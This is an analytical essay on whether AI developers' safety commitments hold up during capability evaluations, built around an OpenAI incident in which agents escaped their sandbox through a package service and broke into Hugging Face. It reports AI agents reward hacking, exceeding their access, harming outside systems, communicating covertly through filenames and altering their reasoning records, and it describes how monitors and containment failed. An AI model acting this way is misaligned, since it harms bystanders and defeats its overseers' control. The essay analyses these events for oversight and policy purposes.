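# Do AI developers' safety commitments give way when they interfere with evaluations? Incentives for containment and disclosure

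## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities. Some tests require the model to do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system. The companies have promised to keep such models contained, to hold back or halt work on a model that becomes too dangerous, and to tell others about serious incidents. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had gained access to outsiders' systems. Critics, including the State of California, argue that the companies keep their promises only until those promises interfere with testing and training. OpenAI, the company under most pressure, replies that every major developer faces the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

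### How a contained test works

A carmaker that wants to know a car's top speed tests it on a closed track without the speed limiter fitted to customers' cars. It also hires a good driver, because a timid driver wouldn't reach that speed. Without the limiter, only the crash barrier protects the people in the next field.

A test of a model's hacking ability has the same parts. The timed lap stands for a *capability evaluation*, a test of the most a model can do in some area. The good driver stands for *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's full ability so that the result does not understate it. The limiter stands for *production safeguards*, meaning the instructions, reviewing systems and classifiers (programs that spot dangerous requests or answers) that surround a model when customers use it. The crash barrier stands for *containment*, the measures that keep a model and its actions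 inside the systems its developer intends it to use.

Containment depends largely on the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that runs a model's actions so that they cannot affect outside systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own account of its worst escape, gives the example of a model editing a PowerPoint on an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. A sandbox can still have connections to other systems. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, because some tasks require the model to install something.

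Safeguards and containment both prevent harm, but they are different things. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, distinguished them in the phrase "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", which Saunders quotes in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*. Testers turn safeguards off to get an accurate measurement. Most of the argument is about containment.

That argument became urgent in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an *internal-only model* (one that a company uses itself but does not release). The models worked as agents, carrying out long chains of actions on their own. They exploited a flaw in the package service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. This was *reward hacking*, earning a good score by a route the task's designers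 did not intend. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write that they know of no earlier confirmed case in which AI models carried out a whole attack on a bystander unprompted.

### What the developers promised

A developer states its safety commitments in a *safety framework*, a published policy that specifies which capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found twelve companies that had one. Nine name capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting a model's development, as opposed to its release.

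Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs appropriate security controls during development and robust safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards against the associated risks during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal-only model below "Critical" is therefore protected almost entirely by security controls, that is, by containment. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the emphasis on release is out of date. He told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

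### Three claims in one

Nobody has made the whole case against the developers in a single piece. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, comes closest, but it contains only allegations about one company. Together with other critics' writing, these allegations amount to three claims that need separate evidence.

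One point is that developers accept weaker containment because strong containment means losing test results or training time. California blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, in a flawed and exploitable environment. Proving the motive would require showing that people at the company knew they had a stronger option and turned it down because of what they would lose. An escape doesn't show that. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that its network controls "balanced security and utility" in light of the threat as it then understood it. This is partial evidence because it means there was a trade-off, but the phrase doesn't show how much utility the company gained or whether anyone had quantified the risk.

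Another part of the claim is that developers do not apply their written commitments when doing so would halt a test. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Two related complaints are separate from this one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a week in which Google's users apparently had a new model while Google pointed to safety tests of the old one. Rewriting a promise, or stretching it at release, may well come from the same pressures, but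 evidence for the claim about tests would have to be a case where a policy required a developer to stop a test and the developer continued it.

The last claim is that developers disclose failures only when disclosure does them little harm or is unavoidable. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives OpenAI some credit for speaking up quickly once it knew, but notes that Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, the blogger linch suspects, because of the delay, that other serious incidents remain unknown. The suspicion is reasonable, but the inference is weak so far as it rests on one late discovery, because a company that had not noticed an incident was not hiding it.

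A developer could be guilty on one count and innocent on the others. It might skimp on the barrier and still publish every crash.

### Four ways containment can be weak

Containment may be weak because someone designed it that way, because the company spent too little on it, because someone made an honest mistake, or because people saw a warning and carried on. We can tell which of these bear on incentives by asking whether the weakness would still have been there if strong containment had required no extra money or time and had not worsened test results.

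A deliberate design choice probably doesn't show that a safety commitment gave way. For example, OpenAI opened the gate for software packages so that models could do their tasks. But Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents access to such a service was unnecessary. If Keirstead is right, the designers gave up security for convenience, which is harder to justify than giving it up for a valid test.

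Developers also stop underinvesting in protection when it is free. Before July, OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

Honest mistakes would still happen in the thought experiment where containment is free. Nobody at OpenAI knew of the flaws that the agents found in the package service, and free containment built on the same service would have had the same flaws. A *misconfiguration*, such as an internet connection left open by accident, is also an honest mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes the escape of a Meta model to one at an outside testing firm. A single mistake of this kind is evidence about competence and the problem's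 difficulty, but it is little evidence about motive. A company that spends too little on checking will make more honest mistakes, though, so a long run of them in the same neglected place starts to look like underinvestment.

Evidence that a developer carried on after a warning is the most damaging to the developer, because it means someone had seen the danger and weighed it against the drawbacks of stopping. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that, after earlier tests, OpenAI was warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. The significance of that warning depends on who heard it and how specific it was.

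Outsiders have trouble telling an honest mistake from underinvestment or a choice to carry on after a warning, as a decision from July shows. Early that month OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service. It repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents got out again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. If so, the restart was an honest mistake. Yet one internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and on-call staff had looked into an alert in June and advised that the test need not stop. To those employees, the restart looks like carrying on after a warning. OpenAI also says that the leaders handling the July response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications, so the fault may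 have been underinvestment in a system for passing warnings upward.

California has not settled the matter either. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which leaves open whether OpenAI noticed them. OpenAI's own wording also varies on this point. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

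Budgets, rejected proposals, and messages between the people on duty would decide between these readings, and the company holds all of them. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had inside access, but their inquiry concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period that "OpenAI defined as in-scope" (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The May sighting and the June alert came before that period. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The inquiry and the subpoenas both fall far short of a *third-party audit*, in which an outside body examines a developer's conduct with access to internal evidence and a duty to report what it finds.

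### What each view predicts

The competing views imply different patterns in the public record, so they can be compared even without the internal files. On the incentive view, developers weaken containment, or delay repairing it, when that saves them time, money or effort. On the mistake view, they misjudge a rapidly changing danger and correct the mistake when they notice it. A third view is that useful tests and tight containment conflict for technical reasons, so developers have to accept some weakness in containment to learn what a model can do.

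If incentives determine response times, developers should act quickly when a test is idle or already broken, and slowly when stopping would interrupt a valuable run. If the failures were mistakes, delay should depend on how hard the signs were to read, and should shrink once people have learned to read them. OpenAI's record before the break-in fits both explanations. Staff let the test continue after the June alert, but acted within a day in July, when the agents' activity had knocked out the package service. By then an interruption had already happened, so stopping would lose less, and the evidence of an intrusion was also much stronger.

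Better evidence may come from how OpenAI applies a rule it adopted afterwards. Under that rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Records of what they do when the activity is an expensive training run would distinguish between the two views quite well, as would a costly halt that nobody outside the company had asked for. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned run on hold. This is evidence against the claim that developers never make sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence against the claim that they do so only once the public is watching.

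A second kind of evidence is where a company's controls are weak. If incentives explain the gaps, protection should be thinnest where controls would slow work or lower scores, and thickest where a failure would reach paying customers. If honest mistakes explain them, they should appear in new or overlooked areas, regardless of how much controls would interfere with the work. If technical necessity explains them, each gap should match something the test requires. The missing monitors fit technical necessity poorly, because a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm does not restrict the model. They also fit a simple incentive explanation poorly, because OpenAI was already running monitors on many of its largest training runs, where computing is expensive and delays are harmful. Honest mistakes and underinvestment both remain possible explanations.

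Escapes, even at several companies, are very weak evidence on whether safety commitments gave way. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, from Axios, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, who called securing test environments by itself a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. Even well-funded barriers will fail. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the suit by pointing out that every major lab had identified the same challenge. That was a fair point about difficulty, but competing companies also share the same incentives.

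California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report *critical safety incidents*, but KQED reports that California's law excludes the kind of internal evaluation OpenAI was running. Companies therefore mostly choose what to publish about their tests, which makes their disclosures easier to interpret. If the incentive view is right, companies should disclose escapes after a victim or rival has spoken, and keep quiet about those with no outside victim. If the mistake view is right, they should volunteer embarrassing cases, and the timing should depend on how long the investigation takes.

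The evidence gives some support to both sides. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic searched its records and found break-ins at three organisations, but only after OpenAI's announcement. That announcement may have given Anthropic a reason to search, or made it less damaging to disclose what it found. In September OpenAI published six reports of concerning model behaviour under a voluntary scheme for *misalignment incidents*, cases where a model acts against its developer's intent, even if no one is harmed. The scheme, described in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, is what one would hope to see from a company that corrects itself. Two months later California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had refused to give details of the full set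 of cases.

Six and 80 may be counts of different things, so the gap between them doesn't prove anything yet. Judging a company's disclosure record requires knowing the total number of incidents as well as the number disclosed. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask every developer how many times in the past year an internal model acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company disclosed to a government body, an affected outsider or the public.

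## The view that incentives favour weak containment

Critics argue that AI developers have an incentive to contain their models too weakly, much as a factory that pays for its own filters, but not for its neighbours' illnesses, will probably buy too few filters. Containment slows down work that a developer values, while most of the people it protects are outside the company. Delays are also easier for the company to notice than the harms that containment prevents. Competitors won't wait for a careful developer to catch up. And because each developer judges whether it has kept its own promises, nobody is well placed to correct it. If all of this is right, even a company staffed by decent people would contain its models less tightly than the public would choose.

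### What containment costs a developer

OpenAI agrees that containment slows research and uses computing power. In July 2026, in its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, it announced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports that after the break-in the company stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The company then checked each workload before letting it resume, and a significant number were still on hold a month later. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses.

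These figures probably overstate the routine burden of containment, because much of the delay came from retrofitting. A company that builds isolated environments from the start doesn't have to halt its research to install them. The 20% overhead is ongoing, but OpenAI was already using monitors on many of its large training runs before July. Containment also serves developers' own interests, because an escape can ruin the test. According to OpenAI, most of the agents in the July incident already had the correct answers through cheating. A score earned that way is weak evidence of whether a model can solve the task.

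The most direct evidence that the burden of containment influenced anyone's decision comes from a New York Times report that appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees told the Times that OpenAI added no security measures. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

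The emails come close to showing a motive, since executives heard that protection was thin and gave the timetable as their reason for carrying on. Their decision would be much harder to excuse if the employees had asked for two days of work on monitors than if they had asked for two months. Executives who believed that the sandbox was secure may also have thought the monitors were redundant.

### Who pays when containment fails

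The direct damage in July fell mostly on outsiders. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and took over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or customer data, but the agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

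The most serious objection to the critics' argument is that an incident can hurt the developer in other ways. Besides the August training pause and California's lawsuit, OpenAI faced a second pause in September after another escape (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicts that the Times story will be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the agents and that punitive damages will be high. Marcus compares the case to that of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose maker was accused of leaving a dangerous fuel tank unrepaired to save money. A company that expects losses on this scale has a strong reason of its own to contain its models.

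The August pause was only partly a result of the incident, though. OpenAI gave a second reason, preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking, and told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Lawsuits and bad publicity also follow only if somebody finds out about an escape, so a developer has less to fear from one it expects to stay hidden.

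A company also can't pay out more than it owns. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face in full, but no developer could compensate a country for a long failure of its power grid. Once the harm exceeds what a developer owns, the share it can pay for shrinks as the harm grows, so its incentive to prevent accidents falls furthest short for the worst ones.

### One alert, in numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company is testing a model when an alert suggests that the model may be escaping containment. Stopping the test would cost $2 million in lost time and computing. Continuing carries a 2% chance of $200 million in harm, of which the company would bear 30%, or $60 million.

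The expected harm from continuing is 2% of $200 million, or $4 million. That is twice the $2 million cost of stopping, so stopping is right for society. But the company's own expected loss from continuing is only 2% of $60 million, or $1.2 million, so it gains $0.8 million on average by continuing. Outsiders, who have no say in the decision, lose $2.8 million on average.

Different numbers would reverse the result. The table gives the point at which stopping becomes the better choice when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

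| Figure that changes | Stopping pays for the company | Stopping is right for society |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping (now $2 million) | below $1.2 million | below $4 million |
| Chance of harm (now 2%) | above 3.3% | above 1% |
| Size of the harm (now $200 million) | above $333 million | above $100 million |
| Company's share of the harm (now 30%) | above 50% | whatever the share |

The company's incentives conflict with society's interests only when the chance of harm is between 1% and 3.3%. Below 1%, continuing is the better choice for society too, and anyone who condemns the decision after an accident is judging with hindsight. Above 3.3%, the company loses by continuing even if it cares about nobody else, so selfishness can't explain a decision to carry on. Either the company misjudged the danger, or the person deciding had different interests from the company's.

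The same calculation can include damage to the company's reputation. If an accident would also drive some customers to competitors, a further loss of $40 million would cancel the gain from continuing, because 2% of $40 million is $0.8 million. That is a small loss for a company with billions in revenue, so the critics' argument is rather fragile at these numbers. It is stronger when the possible harm is larger than the company could ever pay for. If the harm were $2 billion and the company could still lose only $60 million, its calculation would not change and it would continue, but the expected harm would rise to $40 million.

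Such alerts also recur. If the company received fifty like this one, stopping every time would cost it $100 million. Continuing every time would lead, on average, to one accident, for which the company would pay $60 million and outsiders $140 million. After the other forty-nine alerts, the manager who continued would seem to have been right and would have finished on time.

### Speed is easier to measure than safety

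Economists have a standard model of that manager's position. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked what happens when an employer needs two things from an employee but can measure only one of them.

In a simple version of the model, an employee spends *a* hours on speed and *b* hours on containment. The employer can measure only speed, and pays a bonus of *k* for the speed gained from each hour. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, so the cost to the employee, C(*a* + *b*), depends only on the total hours. The employee chooses *a* and *b* to make *ka* − C(*a* + *b*) as large as possible. An extra hour on speed earns *k* and an extra hour on containment earns nothing, so the employee spends every hour on speed, however small the bonus is.

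Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, because they would rather be busy than idle. If *k* is zero, the employee does that amount and has no reason to prefer either task, so the employer can ask for the mix it wants. An employer that badly needs the unmeasured task may therefore do best to pay a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom applied this to teachers, whose pupils' test scores are easier to measure than their curiosity.

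At an AI company, the measured task is finishing and releasing models, and the bonus includes money, promotion and credit for a launch. The exchange that the Times reported looks like the model in one respect, since the executives could cite a release date and the employees had only a worry.

But many people at these companies care about safety for its own sake. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, mention in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on controlling the speed of AI development. The model can allow for such people by giving an employee satisfaction worth *v* for each hour spent on containment. The employee then spends the hours on containment whenever *v* is greater than *k*. Someone who cares a lot will ignore a small bonus, though perhaps not a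 large one. Caring also achieves little without authority. The two employees who emailed the executives evidently cared, but by their account nothing changed.

The multitask model fits senior executives less well, because it assumes that the employer wants both tasks done. If OpenAI's executives thought the release date mattered more than monitoring, staff who hurried were doing what the company wanted, and the comparison with the factory would explain that better. The multitask model is more useful for a company whose leaders sincerely want strong containment and don't get it.

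Holmström and Milgrom suggest measuring the neglected task better, weakening the reward for the other task, or giving the two tasks to different people. OpenAI has begun to measure containment more closely. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity, and managers can count late alerts, unlike accidents that didn't happen. The company has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

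OpenAI has moved away from dividing the work between different people. The Next Web describes a reorganisation that merged safety with research, which OpenAI presented as giving safety a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Both arrangements have merits. A separate safety team has no launch bonus to protect, but colleagues can exclude it when they choose the launch date.

### Competitors who don't wait

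People in the industry accept that competition affects safety. 杨 reports that Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, thinks OpenAI's security is about what one would expect from a lab that grew extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relays a November 2026 Axios report that staff at both companies accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to conceding this in a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz: "We urgently need tools for labs and countries to coordinate on this." The need would hardly be urgent if each lab could count on the others to slow down.

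Yet in the same statement Pachocki announced that OpenAI had slowed some of its training without waiting for anyone. It was less clear whether competitors would follow. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, criticise Anthropic for not responding to OpenAI's pause, given its statements about pausing development and its own security incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that by early October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed the plan.

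Containment is also a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. A developer that stops its largest training run for months may well lose its lead, but it is unlikely to do so by paying a fifth more for computing on a handful of hacking tests. Fear of competitors therefore explains a reluctance to halt a big run better than it explains why OpenAI did not use its monitors on the tests that led to the break-in.

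### Developers as their own judges

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, doubts that there is an outside check that could catch developers if they skimped on containment. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan told reporters in September, according to Gioino. Chan said that models inside the companies often haven't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan also said that running models with cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name one. Sam Manning, also of GovAI, added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning, which makes it harder even for the company to know what happened.

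Chan and Manning wrote a paper about AI speeding up its own development with a group that included Pachocki and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, so they are not hostile outsiders. OpenAI itself wrote that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers of the public versions when they broke into three companies' systems. Both statements support Chan's description of what the companies left out, but that description doesn't explain why they did so. Testers may have left safeguards off to save effort, or because an accurate test required it.

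Jackson and Ford, who write for the AI publication Transformer, complain that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw" in the inquiry into the break-in, although it had personal, institutional and financial interests in the outcome. They give OpenAI credit for inviting independent researchers at all and allow that it may have had legitimate reasons for limiting the inquiry, but they object to the company setting the limits itself. Some critics of the labs go further and want outside evaluators to turn down any job whose scope the developer sets unless they can tell the public about the restriction.

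OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the final word on the company's safety decisions, and OpenAI regularly briefed it on the controls the company introduced in July. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the committee in September. He had written that rapid progress in AI carries a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese news article. Someone with those views is unlikely to approve everything. But the committee can act only on problems it knows about, and it depends on employees to report them.

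### What former staff have said

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to that committee, among others. They argue that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, both of which had been normal at OpenAI. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the break-in. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and has not abandoned its safety commitment. The public can't tell who is right about the dismissals. But the effect on colleagues could be real either way, because people who are unsure what is allowed will tend to avoid even things that are.

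Complaints from OpenAI's safety staff predate 2026. In 2023 the company set up a team to work on controlling very capable AI and promised it 20% of its computing power. The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, left in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His remark deserves some weight because he made it two years before the Hugging Face break-in gave people a reason to criticise OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four senior people in safety, alignment or ethics who left in 2026, but their departures alone are weaker evidence because people change jobs for many reasons.

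David Robinson gives more detailed testimony. He oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's model launches and led the drafting of its current safety framework, then resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay's main charge, that OpenAI's habit of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Robinson blames the pace of work. Constantin quotes his description of a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. According to 华尔街见闻, he also wrote that the sprinting left little chance to consider major changes, so the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

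Robinson gives an example from after the break-in. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert during a training run, but the run continued until someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. If the alert was one of OpenAI's most severe, the company missed its own 30-minute deadline by two hours.

In response to Robinson's essay, OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

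Much of what Robinson describes is inexperience rather than temptation. Robinson calls former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but in three and a half years at OpenAI had not knowingly met one with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote. Such inexperience leads to honest mistakes. But many people in aviation and nuclear power have that experience, and OpenAI could have hired some of them.

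## The view that the failures were mistakes which developers correct

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their containment failed in 2026, but they explain the failures differently from their critics. They say they guarded against the dangers they knew about, the danger grew faster than their precautions, and they have since spent heavily on fixing the problems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quotes Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, as saying in September, "I think it's a combination." Chen said that models had improved faster than OpenAI expected and that there were also things inside the company to fix. The strength of this defence depends largely on whether OpenAI could have known better.

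### What OpenAI was guarding against

Before July, OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and controlled the sandbox's network connections separately. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it wanted to prevent uncontrolled connections, visits to forbidden destinations and network activity that staff couldn't trace. The package service that the agents later exploited to get out was part of this protection, because it meant the sandboxes didn't have to contact the public internet directly.

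OpenAI had also tested the sandbox and believed it was sound. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a commercial product made by another company, JFrog. Security teams tend to plan for human attackers, who can attend to only so many things at once. OpenAI's agents passed their discoveries to agents in other tests, which then built on them.

Some of the trouble started with a simple mistake. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, reports from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference that the person who set up a training exercise in May forgot to provide a file that the agents needed. The agents went looking for it, and within days agents were leaving each other notes on the package service. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has some sympathy with OpenAI, writing "I can see how you might miss" a tiny number of agents leaving messages in filenames.

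These points are fairly convincing about the exact route the agents took, but much less convincing about the general danger. The Stack reports that on 1 July an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a conference that a model might try to take control of its host computer in an overzealous attempt to help. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Anthropic had also disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorised access during internal use, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher.

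So OpenAI knew that models might attack their surroundings, but it apparently didn't expect them to attack the package service rather than the sandbox itself. The Stack takes much the same view, writing that OpenAI's engineers were armour-plating the sandbox while nobody paid enough attention to the bridge leading out of it. That mistake is understandable, but it stopped being an excuse on 5 July, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over the package service.

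Surprising capabilities don't explain much about the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July. Its models had no barrier to defeat, because an outside testing company had accidentally left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames "a failure of operational security" and says that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also blames the models, which were willing to do harm on the real internet to solve a test. They may have convinced themselves that the systems they were attacking were simulated.

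### What ordinary precautions would have done

Many security specialists are unimpressed by talk of unprecedented capabilities. Fried and Sabin note that many think basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Security engineer Marius Horatau makes the case in most detail in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). He points out that browser developers assume an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further barriers and alarms to limit the damage. OpenAI instead put its agents in separate compartments and then connected all the compartments to one service with internet access, a setup Horatau calls "just bad design".

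Two of Horatau's details are particularly awkward for OpenAI. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to a service they could all write to, so they could exchange messages without hacking anything. And after the early intrusions, any agent could still read material that could be used to regain control of the package service. On 19 July, agents from a different model found this material and took over an OpenAI research cluster. The same day, other agents escaped from a compartment by using an operating-system flaw that was already public. OpenAI correctly stresses that neither event contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, but its explanation about previously unknown flaws doesn't cover them.

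Others make similar points. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI who has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Jason Keirstead, who also criticized the package service, told The Stack that high-security tests normally use hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face thought it used old techniques that any capable team of human testers would also have used.

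Some experts judge the developers less harshly. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports their view that standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models that are best at hacking. If so, a company that followed normal practice could still have lost control of its agents. But these experts suggest a fully cordoned-off test environment, and that idea is not new, as Khlaaf's example of nuclear plants shows. OpenAI could have seen the need for one without predicting this particular attack.

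The specialists have therefore seriously weakened the defence that nobody could have known, but they haven't shown why the precautions were missing. Two academics who commented on the incident give different explanations. Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois thinks OpenAI made a mistake. According to Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, Alabi faults the company for relying on an assessment of the model made at the start of the test, when a long task can create new risks as it goes on. Justin Cappos of New York University thinks the problem is underinvestment and, according to NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, blames competitive pressure.

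I don't think skipping a basic precaution is necessarily stronger evidence of bad motives than skipping an unusual one. For example, avoiding a shared login is a basic precaution that OpenAI skipped, but it removed the login from new work within two days of discovering the July compromise.

The basic failings listed in Horatau are about equally likely whether the cause was carelessness or too little spending on checks, so they give little reason to favor either explanation. A company that saves almost nothing by leaving out a precaution has probably been careless, but one that spends too little on checking will also leave many gaps that would be cheap to fix.

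### What the companies changed

OpenAI's main correction is to monitor far more of its work. It now requires monitors to read a model's reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most severe alerts page people at any hour.

OpenAI has two 30-minute targets, one for raising an alert and one for either clearing it or pausing the activity. If both are met, the pause comes about an hour after the first flag. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several clusters of its computers. In an hour they could still have done some harm, but they probably would not have got that far.

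Some of the plan was unfinished when OpenAI published it in late August. The company was still developing tools to stop all evaluations of a given kind at once, and a system to end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert. It had already removed the package service from the research environment and begun adding a second, independent layer of network controls. OpenAI writes that it moved staff to security, safety and alignment and paused some training, and that this work came at "significant cost and delays" to its research.

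Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule in one respect, because the test stops without anyone having to decide to stop it. Outside organisations also test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic asked them to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, to let the model try to escape under close supervision first, and to make sure that the tasks can be solved.

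These are substantial changes, and the companies were frank about why they needed them. OpenAI voluntarily told the public that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, which a company concerned only with its reputation might have kept quiet.

### Corrections before and after exposure

OpenAI announced its plan after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, when the industry was watching. At that point, a company would correct the failure whether it had made an honest mistake or had cut corners and been caught, so the plan is weak evidence of an honest mistake. Corrections that a developer made when no outsiders were watching are better evidence.

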